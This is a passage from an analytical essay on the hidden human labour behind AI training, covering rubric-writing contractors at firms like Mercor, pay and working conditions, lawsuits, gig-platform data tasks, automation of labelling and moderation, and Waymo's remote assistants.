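| A question about other damage, such as holes or stains | 3 |
| Advice to look up the state's deadline for returning deposits | 2 |
| Advice to photograph the walls | 1 |
| A specific deadline, given without knowing the state | −4 |

The chatbot writes several answers, and a second language model checks each one against the list. One answer explains ordinary wear, asks about holes and confidently gives a 30-day deadline, so it scores 4 + 3 − 4 = 3. Another explains ordinary wear and tells the landlord to look up the deadline and photograph the walls, which scores 7. The training program then adjusts the chatbot to make answers like the second more likely. Developers repeat this with many rubrics, hoping the chatbot will learn habits, such as not guessing at deadlines, that carry over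 to questions no lawyer has written about.

A ranking records which answer somebody preferred but not why, and a contractor without legal training might well prefer the first answer because it sounds decisive. The rubric puts the lawyer's reasons into the training, but a chatbot can earn points by mentioning everything a lawyer might ask for, whether or not the landlord needs it. The points also reflect one lawyer's judgment on questions where others might disagree, such as how much worse a wrong deadline is than a missing one.

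Rubrics have created several related jobs. Some people grade other people's rubrics, and some write the ideal answer, known as a "golden output". Others write out every step that led them to that answer, in the style of a chatbot's reasoning. Developers often want only questions that their model gets wrong, so workers also have to write these "stumpers". In one kind of project, teams of bankers or consultants are given email accounts and calendars and produce a hundred or more documents for an imaginary business, such as a mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team then uses the documents to write stumpers.

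### The firms

Mercor is probably the best known of the firms that recruit these experts. Its three founders were 19 when they started it in 2023 as a site that used AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology companies. AI developers kept asking it for people who could produce training data, so it switched to that business, and by 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as clients, and reports that Mercor recruited Uber's former chief product officer, Sundeep Jain, to run its operations. Bloomberg Government's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing pitch themselves as something like Uber for people who train AI.

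Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates available. Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators and platinum-selling musicians, and runs much of its work through a site called Data Annotation Tech. Handshake, a careers site for students and graduates, started offering AI training work in 2025, when its ordinary job listings fell by more than 16%.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions advertised rates of $150 an hour or more, and the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives a much higher figure. But The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a little over $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each. At $100 an hour, that is an hour and twenty minutes of work. Either most contractors work few hours on a typical day, or most earn far less than the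 headline rates, but the total doesn't show which.

### The working day

Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, most of whom asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. One of them, Katya, had lost her career in content marketing to ChatGPT. She applied to Mercor through an on-camera interview with an AI called Melvin, and its questions about her CV were sensible. Mercor then had her sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. Her job was to write prompts, ideal answers and rubrics, which took several hours each. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was very good. Two days after she started, Mercor paused the project, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it had ended.

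Katya never learned whose AI she was training. Managers spoke of "the client", and projects had codenames. Workers who do find out the client's name aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues. Some are so worried about breaking this rule that they replace even the codenames when they discuss projects online, calling a project named Raven "Poe".

Chris, who used to draft episodes of an unscripted television show, worked under software called Insightful, which tracked his time to the second and could deduct minutes it classed as unproductive. If he stopped typing, it prompted him to say whether he was working. When a task ran over its target time, he turned the software off and kept working unpaid, because he had seen colleagues admit to going over and disappear the next day. A contractor on $50 an hour who records only the target time of three and a half hours earns $175 for the task. If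 the task takes five hours, that is $35 an hour, or $25 after counting two hours spent waiting for it to appear.

The companies say they need the software to record hours accurately and to catch workers using AI, which would defeat the purpose of paying for human expertise. They have a point, since one retail specialist admitted getting help from three chatbots. But this was after Mercor cut her target time from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, so the pressure to work faster probably caused some of the cheating.

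Some of the stopping and starting comes from the way developers build models. For example, a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders a batch of data from a firm like Mercor. Chemists produce it, and the project stops while the developer tests the effect. The developer may then want something slightly different that takes longer than the firm had allowed for in its price, so the firm cuts pay or shortens the target times. Or the developer may switch to a competitor. A senior employee at one data firm told Dzieza that developers did not keep the firms informed either.

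The firms pass all of this uncertainty on to contractors, because keeping spare contractors costs almost nothing. An AI can interview any number of applicants. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) reports that Mercor pays people $250 for recruiting someone else. Tasks also go quickly because there is a large surplus of approved workers. On Katya's second project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone would "jump on them like piranhas".

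Mercor's largest known pay cut came in November 2025. About 5,000 people had been tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. Mercor ended the project early and removed them from its Slack workspace, the chat system they used for work. It then invited them to a new project at $16 an hour that turned out to be the same job. The new workspace had no help channel, and workers could no longer send one another private messages.

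Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many of the complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job. That may be true of some, but it doesn't explain the pay cut. Nearly all of Dzieza's interviewees said that demands rose and pay fell as projects went on, though thirty people can't represent 30,000, and those with a grievance have more reason to talk to a reporter. Work also ends abruptly on other platforms. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler wrote in Longreads that four platforms hired and dismissed her on seven projects between February and April 2026, usually by cutting off her access without a message. Workers on Surge AI's site call it "the dash of death" when they log in to find no tasks and no explanation.

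### The union's survey

The fullest figures on American data workers come from AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025. AWU-CWA is the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and TechEquity is a campaign group. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 people and interviewed 15 of them. Most of these people were rating search results and chatbot answers for large outsourcing firms, a long way from the top of Mercor's pay scale:

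| Status | Share of respondents | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |

Overall, median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said their employer paid them for time when no tasks were available. For someone with the median pay and hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting would reduce hourly pay to $11.76. Training could be unpaid too, for 56% of contractors and 25% of employees. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a similar problem in Europe, where a worker called John spent two unpaid hours preparing for a project that never started.

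The organisers tested the survey on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through workers' networks. TechEquity and AWU-CWA's questionnaire, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, stated that the results would support organisations trying to "build worker power", which probably attracted people who wanted a union. Some findings rest on very few answers. 73% believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period once they counted waiting, but only 22 people had ever done the calculation. The report is also careless in places, giving the share of contractors as 23% in one passage and 19% in another.

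Its claim that American data workers face conditions like those in poorer countries is partly right. They face much the same waiting, unexplained suspensions and secrecy. Their pay is higher, since $15 an hour is about seven times what Sama's moderators made, but living in the United States also costs far more. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance such as food aid or Medicaid.

Many still wanted to keep these jobs. A third of those who answered the question about disability had one, and others were caring for relatives. One person had moved to online work after catching Covid three times in an on-campus job. Respondents liked working from home and taking breaks when they needed them, and some had made friends. A Telus worker in Virginia said the job "could be perfect" if the company fixed some of its problems. Lakshya, the paralysed engineer in Delhi, had found work on UHRS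 after a year of rejections elsewhere. Better pay would help people in his position much more than a campaign that ended the work.

### Google's raters

Several interviewees worked on Google's products through GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself and gets others from at least seven staffing firms, including Digitive and Cynet. A Digitive worker could rate Google's AI for GlobalLogic without receiving the holiday pay or sick leave that GlobalLogic's own staff had.

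These raters check a chatbot's answers for accuracy, relevance and tone. One had about five minutes per task and said they felt like "a factory worker for knowledge". Managers compared raters' speed with an average time per task. The head of Google's rating projects at one firm reportedly warned staff that they would lose their jobs if they did not speed up, because the firm had not yet secured the contract. Another worker in the study, who had a doctorate, said their employer had looked for experts in particular areas of biology but now gave them the same tasks as everyone else.

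Raters' speed and expertise matter because their ratings affect what the chatbot tells the public. Until late 2024, Google encouraged raters to skip specialised answers they could not judge. It then told them to rate the parts they understood. A rater without medical training might correctly approve the clear English in an answer about a drug but miss a wrong dose. The change could also produce useful ratings that nobody would otherwise have made, and the survey cannot show which effect was larger.

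Raters' expertise didn't always count for much. A business specialist at Outlier, a Scale AI platform, said a reviewer with no business background had marked down one of their answers. When workers appealed, managers often told them to raise their average by doing more tasks. Experts who write rubrics can put their own judgment into the data, whereas labellers in Argentina had to follow categories that clients wrote. But the experts still depend on a reviewer who may not be able to tell whether they are right.

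### Contractors in court

American workers have challenged this arrangement mainly by suing over their status as contractors. Dzieza counted three class actions against Mercor in the six months to March 2026, and earlier suits against Surge AI and Scale AI. Scale AI was settling. Moneywise later reported that cases over Mercor's use of contractors were still open. The plaintiffs argue that the firms are employers because they have "extraordinary control" over the work. The firms train people to do tasks that exist only on their platforms, time them and remove those who fall behind.

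The claim looks at least as strong as the Uber drivers' did, because Uber did not record what a driver was doing from second to second, and a driver could take the same skill to Lyft or a taxi company. In the firms' favour, some contractors are moonlighting professionals with their own practices, who look much more like independent businesses than Chris does. California's Proposition 22 does not help Mercor, because it covers only app-based drivers and couriers. The state's stricter law on contractors still applies, although it exempts some professions.

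The outcome would matter most for the lowest-paid workers. Mercor's $16 rate for tagging videos was below the minimum wage in California and some other states, so it was lawful there only if the workers were contractors. A supervisor wrote on Slack that the company would not actively hire in those states but would let people already on the project continue.

Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor, thinks data workers are easier to replace than drivers, despite their degrees. Uber needs drivers in Los Angeles to operate there, so a city or state can regulate it, whereas a data firm can recruit somewhere cheaper. This is a serious problem for anyone labelling videos, but less so for a specialist in American tax law, who has fewer competitors abroad.

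### What higher pay changes

High hourly pay makes some of the earlier complaints much less serious. A crowdworker on $2 an hour could lose half an hour to searching for work and still be badly paid for the rest, while a doctor on $150 an hour who loses the same half-hour still earns $75. A playwright told Dzieza that the work brought in $10,000 a month, and a contractor interviewed by Advisor Perspectives expected never to make as much again, so it would be wrong to call these people an underclass.

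For people without another income, though, the year's total pay matters most. Thirty hours a week at $50 an hour comes to $18,000 if the work lasts 12 weeks, less than the $22,620 the median worker in the union's survey would make from a full year at $15 an hour. A linguist whom Dzieza interviewed had steady work writing rubrics for a year. The project ended once the model could answer nearly everything he asked, and five months later he had found no other work.

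The difference Schor and colleagues found between workers who depended on a platform and those who didn't therefore probably matters as much here as it did for couriers and drivers. A lawyer with a practice can ignore a message at 7 pm, but Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, could not. She told Dzieza that she had screamed at her child while racing to finish tasks. Drivers valued flexible hours because they could usually find some work whenever they chose to start. Mimi's contract may have let her choose her hours too, but Mercor decided when to release tasks.

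Workers still know much less than the companies, and high pay may make this worse, because expensive data gives developers more reason to keep secrets. Matthew McMullen, who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, argues that this secrecy holds down pay, because experts who cannot describe their past work cannot use it to ask the next firm for more. Gray and Suri wanted crowdworkers to be able to take their ratings from one platform to another, but a confidentiality agreement can prevent a rubric writer from even describing the job in any detail on a CV.

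Many of these workers now have human managers. Early recruits to Mercor liked having supervisors they could ask for help, which Mechanical Turk never provided. But several experienced professionals complained that the supervisors were in their early twenties and could not answer their questions. Chris once asked for guidance and got a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, with the caption "Use your judgment."

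Workers no longer have to search for one another, because the company puts hundreds or thousands of them in the same Slack workspace. They can compare notes more easily there, but the company can also more easily stop them. Mercor removed private messages when it cut the video taggers' pay, and its representatives quickly deleted complaints from the Reddit forum they moderated. Workers then set up two forums of their own, much as crowdworkers had done more than a decade earlier.

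### AI tasks for drivers and couriers

Uber had meanwhile entered the same business. In October 2025 it announced that some American drivers would be able to earn money from "digital tasks" in their driver app, such as recording themselves speaking or uploading a restaurant menu. The tasks come from Uber AI Solutions, a division that sells data labelling and testing to other companies. Design Compass' *Uber Digital Tasks Unveils AI Data Labeling Revenue Model* (2025) reports that Uber also bought Segments.ai, a Belgian labelling start-up, to strengthen the division. Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, had said in June that drivers and couriers were already labelling maps and grading AI answers, according to Sherwood News' *Uber launches “digital tasks” in the US*.

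The terms are better than Mechanical Turk's in some ways. Drivers see the pay and estimated time before they accept a task, and usually get the money within 24 hours, according to Particle's *Uber Launches U.S. Pilot Paying Drivers for AI-Training Microtasks*. They are not allowed to do tasks while driving. Uber does not tell them which company is buying the data, but says it will not use the data for self-driving cars.

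The pay is small, at up to $1 for a Spanish-language menu, according to Capital Brief's *Uber pays drivers to help train AI models in US pilot*. A driver who uploads two menus while waiting for passengers adds at most $2 to that hour's earnings. Drivers may welcome this, since waiting is otherwise unpaid. But if the tasks attracted more drivers, each might wait longer for a trip, as happened after fare increases. Uber executive Kansal told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the tasks were meant to attract drivers. He denied that Uber was preparing to replace them, pointing out that it had hundreds of autonomous vehicles and 8.5 to 9 million drivers.

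Casilli (2025) argues in *AI, Uber, and the Great Digital Labor Convergence* that Uber has extracted data from drivers for years and that the only change is that it now pays them for it. He is right that every trip already gives Uber information about routes and what drivers will accept, but drivers produce that information in the course of driving. Reading a script aloud in a parked car is extra work, and a driver can decline it without giving up the trips.

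In March 2026, the American delivery company DoorDash introduced Tasks, which pays couriers to photograph dishes or record everyday activities (DoorDash, 2026). Some tasks fit around deliveries, such as scanning supermarket shelves. Others involve no delivery and appear in a separate app. *DoorDash's New Paid Tasks Turn Couriers into AI and Robot Trainers* (Lung, 2026) lists loading a dishwasher, washing dishes by hand, folding clothes and holding an unscripted conversation in Spanish. DoorDash uses the recordings to evaluate its own AI models and those of its partners. On a page for developers, it quotes a description of its more than eight million workers as a potential "physical-world data collection layer" for AI companies. That figure counts all the workers DoorDash could ask, whether or not they have filmed anything.

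Robot makers want such footage because household work is hard to describe in words. Someone folding a shirt adjusts their grip without thinking when the cloth slips, and a video captures the movement even if they couldn't explain it. Filming also brings the job into the worker's home, where a courier recording a sink full of dishes may also record a child's voice or the letters on the counter. The developer pays for the clip once and can reuse it long afterwards.

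Couriers have less bargaining power over this footage than lawyers have over rubrics, because nearly anyone can wash dishes. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Dzieza that workers may need organisations like unions to own such data collectively, so that companies cannot buy it from whoever asks the lowest price. No such organisation yet negotiates for DoorDash's couriers. According to The Next Web (2026), the couriers can also earn about $11 for driving to a Waymo self-driving car in Atlanta and closing a door a passenger left open, because the car cannot move until the door is shut.

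## Whether better AI needs fewer hidden workers, 2022 to 2026

The courier who closes a Waymo's door in Atlanta has a job that exists only because software replaced the driver. This fits Gray and Suri's paradox of automation's last mile, in which each advance in automation creates new tasks for people. But closing a door takes one person a few minutes, while a driver would have been in the car for the whole shift. The paradox combines three claims, and different evidence would count against each:

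| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Software takes over tasks that people used to do | After years of attempts at automation, as many people as before still do the same tasks |
| Each advance creates new tasks for people | After a major advance, developers find nothing new to pay people for |
| The total amount of human work does not fall | Paid hours fall for several years while the use of AI grows |

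Gray and Suri say outright that software takes over old tasks and creates new ones. They come close to a claim about the total amount of human work when they predict that digital assistants will need "more and more people" to step in where AI falls short. That total matters much more to workers than whether new tasks appear. The claim about new tasks is also hard to refute, because somebody can nearly always find one, such as closing a door.

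The amount of human work depends on how much people use the software as well as how good it is. Suppose a program handles 1,000 cases a day and sends 100 of them, or 10%, to people. It then improves until it sends only 1%. If it now handles 20,000 cases a day, people deal with 200, twice as many as before. If it handles 5,000, they deal with 50, half as many. But the cases that still reach people are probably harder, and if each takes twice as long, those 50 take as much work as the original 100.

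### Labels and feedback from software

Sorting texts into categories was ordinary Mechanical Turk work until chatbots could do it. In 2023, Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues tested ChatGPT on tasks such as identifying a text's topic and the writer's stance. According to *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), ChatGPT was more accurate than both crowdworkers and trained annotators, and cost about a thirtieth as much as Mechanical Turk.

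Later comparisons also favour language models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave labelling tasks from 14 published papers to language models and to 165 American crowdworkers. The models agreed with the papers' human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, while the crowdworkers agreed with the coders less. Crowdworkers also disagreed more about the texts on which the models disagreed, so some of the disagreement probably came from the texts themselves.

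The savings depend on the model. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), paying three crowdworkers to label an example cost £0.41. A model running on the researchers' own computers would cost at most a quarter of a US cent per example, but GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model, would cost about 36 cents.

Careless work raises the real cost of using crowdworkers. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people and language models whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to discard the answers of 23 of the 41 workers and still pay them, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75. Ipeirotis described this problem in 2010 as a market for lemons, but requesters who give up on crowdworkers can now turn to software.

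Models still make mistakes that a requester may not notice. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites research from 2023 and 2024 in which small changes to the instructions changed a model's labels, and models did worse on hate speech and sarcasm. Current models may do better. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of how writers express opinions, recommends checking a model against human labels for every new task. This keeps some people in work, but not many. If people label 1,000 posts to test a model that then labels 100,000, they do about 1% of the labelling.

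Software has also taken over some of the feedback that trains chatbots. In December 2022, researchers at Anthropic described Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model compares two answers against a written list of principles and picks the better one. Its choices help train the reward model, as contractors' rankings did at OpenAI. Anthropic used AI to judge which answers were harmful but still relied on people to judge which were helpful. Rubrics save labour in a similar way, since a model can grade thousands of answers against one lawyer's list.

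These changes seem to have hurt generalists most. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had dismissed about 500 general annotators while planning to hire many more specialists. Amazon's closure of Mechanical Turk a year later fits this pattern but is weak evidence of automation, because clients had been moving work to outsourcing firms and specialised platforms since about 2018.

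### Crowdworkers who used chatbots

Some crowdworkers automated their own jobs before requesters did. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise the abstracts of research papers. Using keystroke records and a program that recognises machine-written text, they estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The researchers acknowledge that the share may be lower on other tasks, because language models are particularly good at summarising.

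Workers had a good reason to use chatbots, since somebody who earns $3 an hour can earn $6 by finishing each task in half the time, provided there are enough tasks. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put chatbot use at about 30% when the instructions did not mention it. Asking workers not to use chatbots and disabling copy and paste cut that by about half.

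The follow-up also found that summaries written with a chatbot were good but very similar to one another. A requester who only wants a summary may not mind that a chatbot helped write it. But a psychologist studying how people write learns nothing about that from these summaries, and a developer who wanted human examples has paid to train one model on another's output. Researchers now take precautions. *Observational Equivalence* disabled copy and paste for its crowdworkers, and *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) asked researchers which platforms produced the most machine-written text and whether they had changed their methods because of it.

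Here software was passing for a crowdworker, whereas the imitators that Tubaro and colleagues describe are people passing for software. Payments to crowdworkers since 2022 therefore overstate how much of the work people did.

### Moderators

The clearest evidence of job losses comes from content moderation. Software was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). That headline is misleading, because the plan is for AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for certain formats by the end of the year, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), which relies on the Financial Times. If Meta did this for all its content, people's share of the work would fall from a half to a tenth, and the number of posts needing review would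 have to grow fivefold to keep all the current reviewers in work.

Meta's staff told the Guardian in November that moderation now ran on "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their people (Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). TikTok has also been replacing moderators with AI, and some of those it dismissed are fighting back (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that cuts in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers, but that the platforms were moving part of the work elsewhere. Dismissals in Dublin do not count as automation if workers in a cheaper country take over the same queue.

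According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Gray argued during the pandemic that AI was not good enough at interpretive work such as moderation unless people were involved. Meta now says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Meta employees say the software misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removes posts it should leave up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

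Both could be right. Suppose nine in ten posts are in English, and human moderators make 10 mistakes per hundred decisions in every language. If the software makes 8 in English and 15 in other languages, it averages 8.7, which is 13% fewer, even though mistakes in other languages have risen by half. Meta could show whether this is happening by publishing its results for each language. Apart from accuracy, software also spares moderators in Nairobi from having to watch the posts it removes.

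### What developers spend on people

Developers have meanwhile been spending much more on experts. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 feature in The Verge (unrelated to the book of the same name), says there are no good statistics but gives a rough estimate of more than $10 billion for 2025, nearly all of it from about five companies. *A Stargate for Data*, a later blog post by willdepue, puts spending at roughly $7 billion a year, excluding developers' in-house work. The later estimate is lower, so the two cannot be used to measure how fast spending is growing.

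Mercor's accounts are better evidence. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that the company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and that 91% of it came from companies that build AI models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese account of the same documents by 茄子 (2026), reports that about two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors. Their share averaged about $2.3 million a day over the half-year, and by August Mercor was paying out more than $4 million a day.

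This is strong evidence that better AI has created new paid work for people. But spending is a poor measure of how much, because experts are paid so much more than crowdworkers. A million dollars buys 200,000 hours from labellers at $5 an hour, but only 10,000 hours from lawyers at $100.

Mercor also expects to keep a larger share of its revenue. It told investors that its gross margin, the share left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, would rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. If contractors' pay remains most of those costs, that pay would fall as a share of revenue, from about two thirds to less than half. Contractors could still earn more in total, because Mercor expects revenue to keep growing.

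Whether human data looks expensive depends on the comparison. ddkang estimates in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that it costs more than the computing needed for post-training, the later stages in which a model learns from rankings, rubrics and similar material. But Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is about as much as The Verge estimates the whole industry spent on human data in all of 2025. Both comparisons can be right, because Anthropic's spending covers far more than post-training.

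### The people behind robotaxis

Robotaxis allow a more direct comparison, because the job they replace is easy to measure. When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it can send a request to a remote centre, where a human agent looks at the scene and advises it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's fleet of 3,000 cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, with about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, or about one for every 43 cars.

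Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, equal to about 300 full-time jobs, or less than two minutes per ride. Waymo's cars drove about ten miles per ride, which would take a human driver half an hour at the 20 miles an hour that Mishel assumed for Uber drivers. If only remote agents are counted, Waymo would have to provide about 17 rides for every one it took from a driver before the hours of human work returned to their old level.

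Robotaxis need other workers besides remote assistants. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviews a depot worker who cleans up what passengers leave in the back seat. If each car needed an hour of depot work a day, that would add about three minutes of work per ride, more than remote assistance does. Even counting cleaners and the couriers who close doors, a robotaxi ride probably takes far less human work than one with a driver.

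About half of Waymo's remote agents are in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half are in the Philippines (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The arrangement resembles Gray and Suri's story of Ayesha in Hyderabad, except that the cars no longer have drivers.

Waymo says its remote agents do not steer or drive, and that the car can reject their advice. Only its US team for crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car (The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). That team can prompt the car forward at two miles an hour, which Waymo says has happened only in training (Interaksyon, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*). Tesla's remote staff can take control and drive at up to ten miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report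 by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven self-driving companies.

Markey's report gives reasons to doubt that agents only advise. American safety investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from an agent. Markey also objects that agents abroad need only a local driving licence, and that messages take longer to reach them. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 250 milliseconds for agents abroad and 150 for those in the United States. The extra tenth of a second probably matters little when a stationary car needs help with a blocked road, but could matter more if the car is moving.

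All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in. This is the most important missing figure because it is the share of cases that software still sends to people. The number of agents gives only a loose upper limit on requests. If each request took 30 seconds and agents were never idle, they could answer about 1.4 million a week, or one for every three miles driven. The true number must be lower, since agents have to be free when a car needs help, but requests could still be common.

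Evidence about drivers' earnings is much thinner. A union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta says Waymo is pushing down their pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*). That is plausible, because passengers who choose a robotaxi leave fewer trips for drivers. But pay could also have fallen because more drivers joined or Uber changed its prices. Worldwide, the effect must still be tiny, since Uber's drivers vastly outnumbered its autonomous vehicles in 2025.

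A good test would compare trips, hours and hourly pay over time in cities where Waymo has started service and in similar cities where it has not. Hourly pay could fall and then recover because some drivers worked less or left, as happened after Uber's fare cuts, so a study that measured only hourly pay would miss the people who lost their income.

### What the book said AI could not do

Several of Gray and Suri's remarks about the limits of AI are out of date. They wrote that, beyond some basic decisions, AI could not function without people in the loop. Chatbots now answer questions on almost any subject without a person seeing them. Software can recognise a camelback couch, tell a thumb from a penis, and caption and translate a video as it plays. It can manage a calendar and book flights without the growing staff of helpers that Gray and Suri predicted.

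Their example of choosing a wedding venue is now much less convincing. People still want different things, but a chatbot can ask a couple what they want, and training on rankings or rubrics does not require a single right answer. Correcting a tax return is a better example of a task that is still difficult, since willdepue thinks models remain weaker at accounting than at programming because developers have less accounting data.

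Gray and Suri were also right that unforeseen situations keep arising. In August 2026, Waymo's cars were operating in 15 American cities and still encountering situations they were not prepared to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

### Two forecasts

Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, forecasts that human input will keep growing as it moves to harder tasks. His *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), which announced an investment valuing the company at $20 billion, points to more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with tasks on which nobody has yet tested AI. Foody has an obvious interest in the forecast, and the five million experts he counts in Mercor's network are a poor measure of demand, since the company pays fewer than 1% of that number on a given day.

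Willdepue argues that developers have used most of the good public text on the internet, while much of what people know about their jobs exists only in private files or in their heads. The last pieces of this knowledge may also be worth the most, because a company that can automate 99% of a job still has to employ someone until it can automate the rest. Willdepue expects developers to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030, though not all of that would pay people to produce it. Spending would have to nearly double every year to reach that figure from $7 billion in four years. Willdepue expects the demand to last only until AI can do nearly everything else.

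The opposite forecast is that human input will shrink to very little. Much of what a labeller contributes is ordinary good judgment, which models increasingly have. Models can also practise in simulated office software, where a program checks whether they finished the task. What they learn in one field may carry over to others. Even willdepue accepts that a person can learn a subject from one textbook while a model may need hundreds, so more efficient learning could sharply reduce the demand for new material. Palazzolo's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* suggests that the boom in data firms may soon pass, partly because developers can easily switch between them.

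Human work could shrink even if new tasks keep appearing. Suppose developers find three new kinds of task a year, and each needs 10,000 people until models learn to do it. If that takes a year, 30,000 people have work at any one time. If it takes a month, the average falls to 2,500. The linguist wrote rubrics for a year, but one example is not enough to tell whether models are taking over tasks sooner than before.

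So far, the evidence suggests that routine labelling and moderation work is shrinking while expert work is growing, at least in money terms. The net change in hours is unknown because nobody has published the hours worked on each. Data firms and outsourcing companies could report each year the paid hours for each kind of task and how long each kind lasted. Meta and Waymo could report how many cases they send to people and how long each case takes.

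Developers could also test directly how much they still need people. They could train one version of a model with new work from experts and another with only AI-produced material, then have professionals judge both on tasks neither had seen. Human input would still be worth buying if the version trained with experts' work kept the same lead year after year, but developers would have little reason to keep paying for it if that lead shrank towards nothing.
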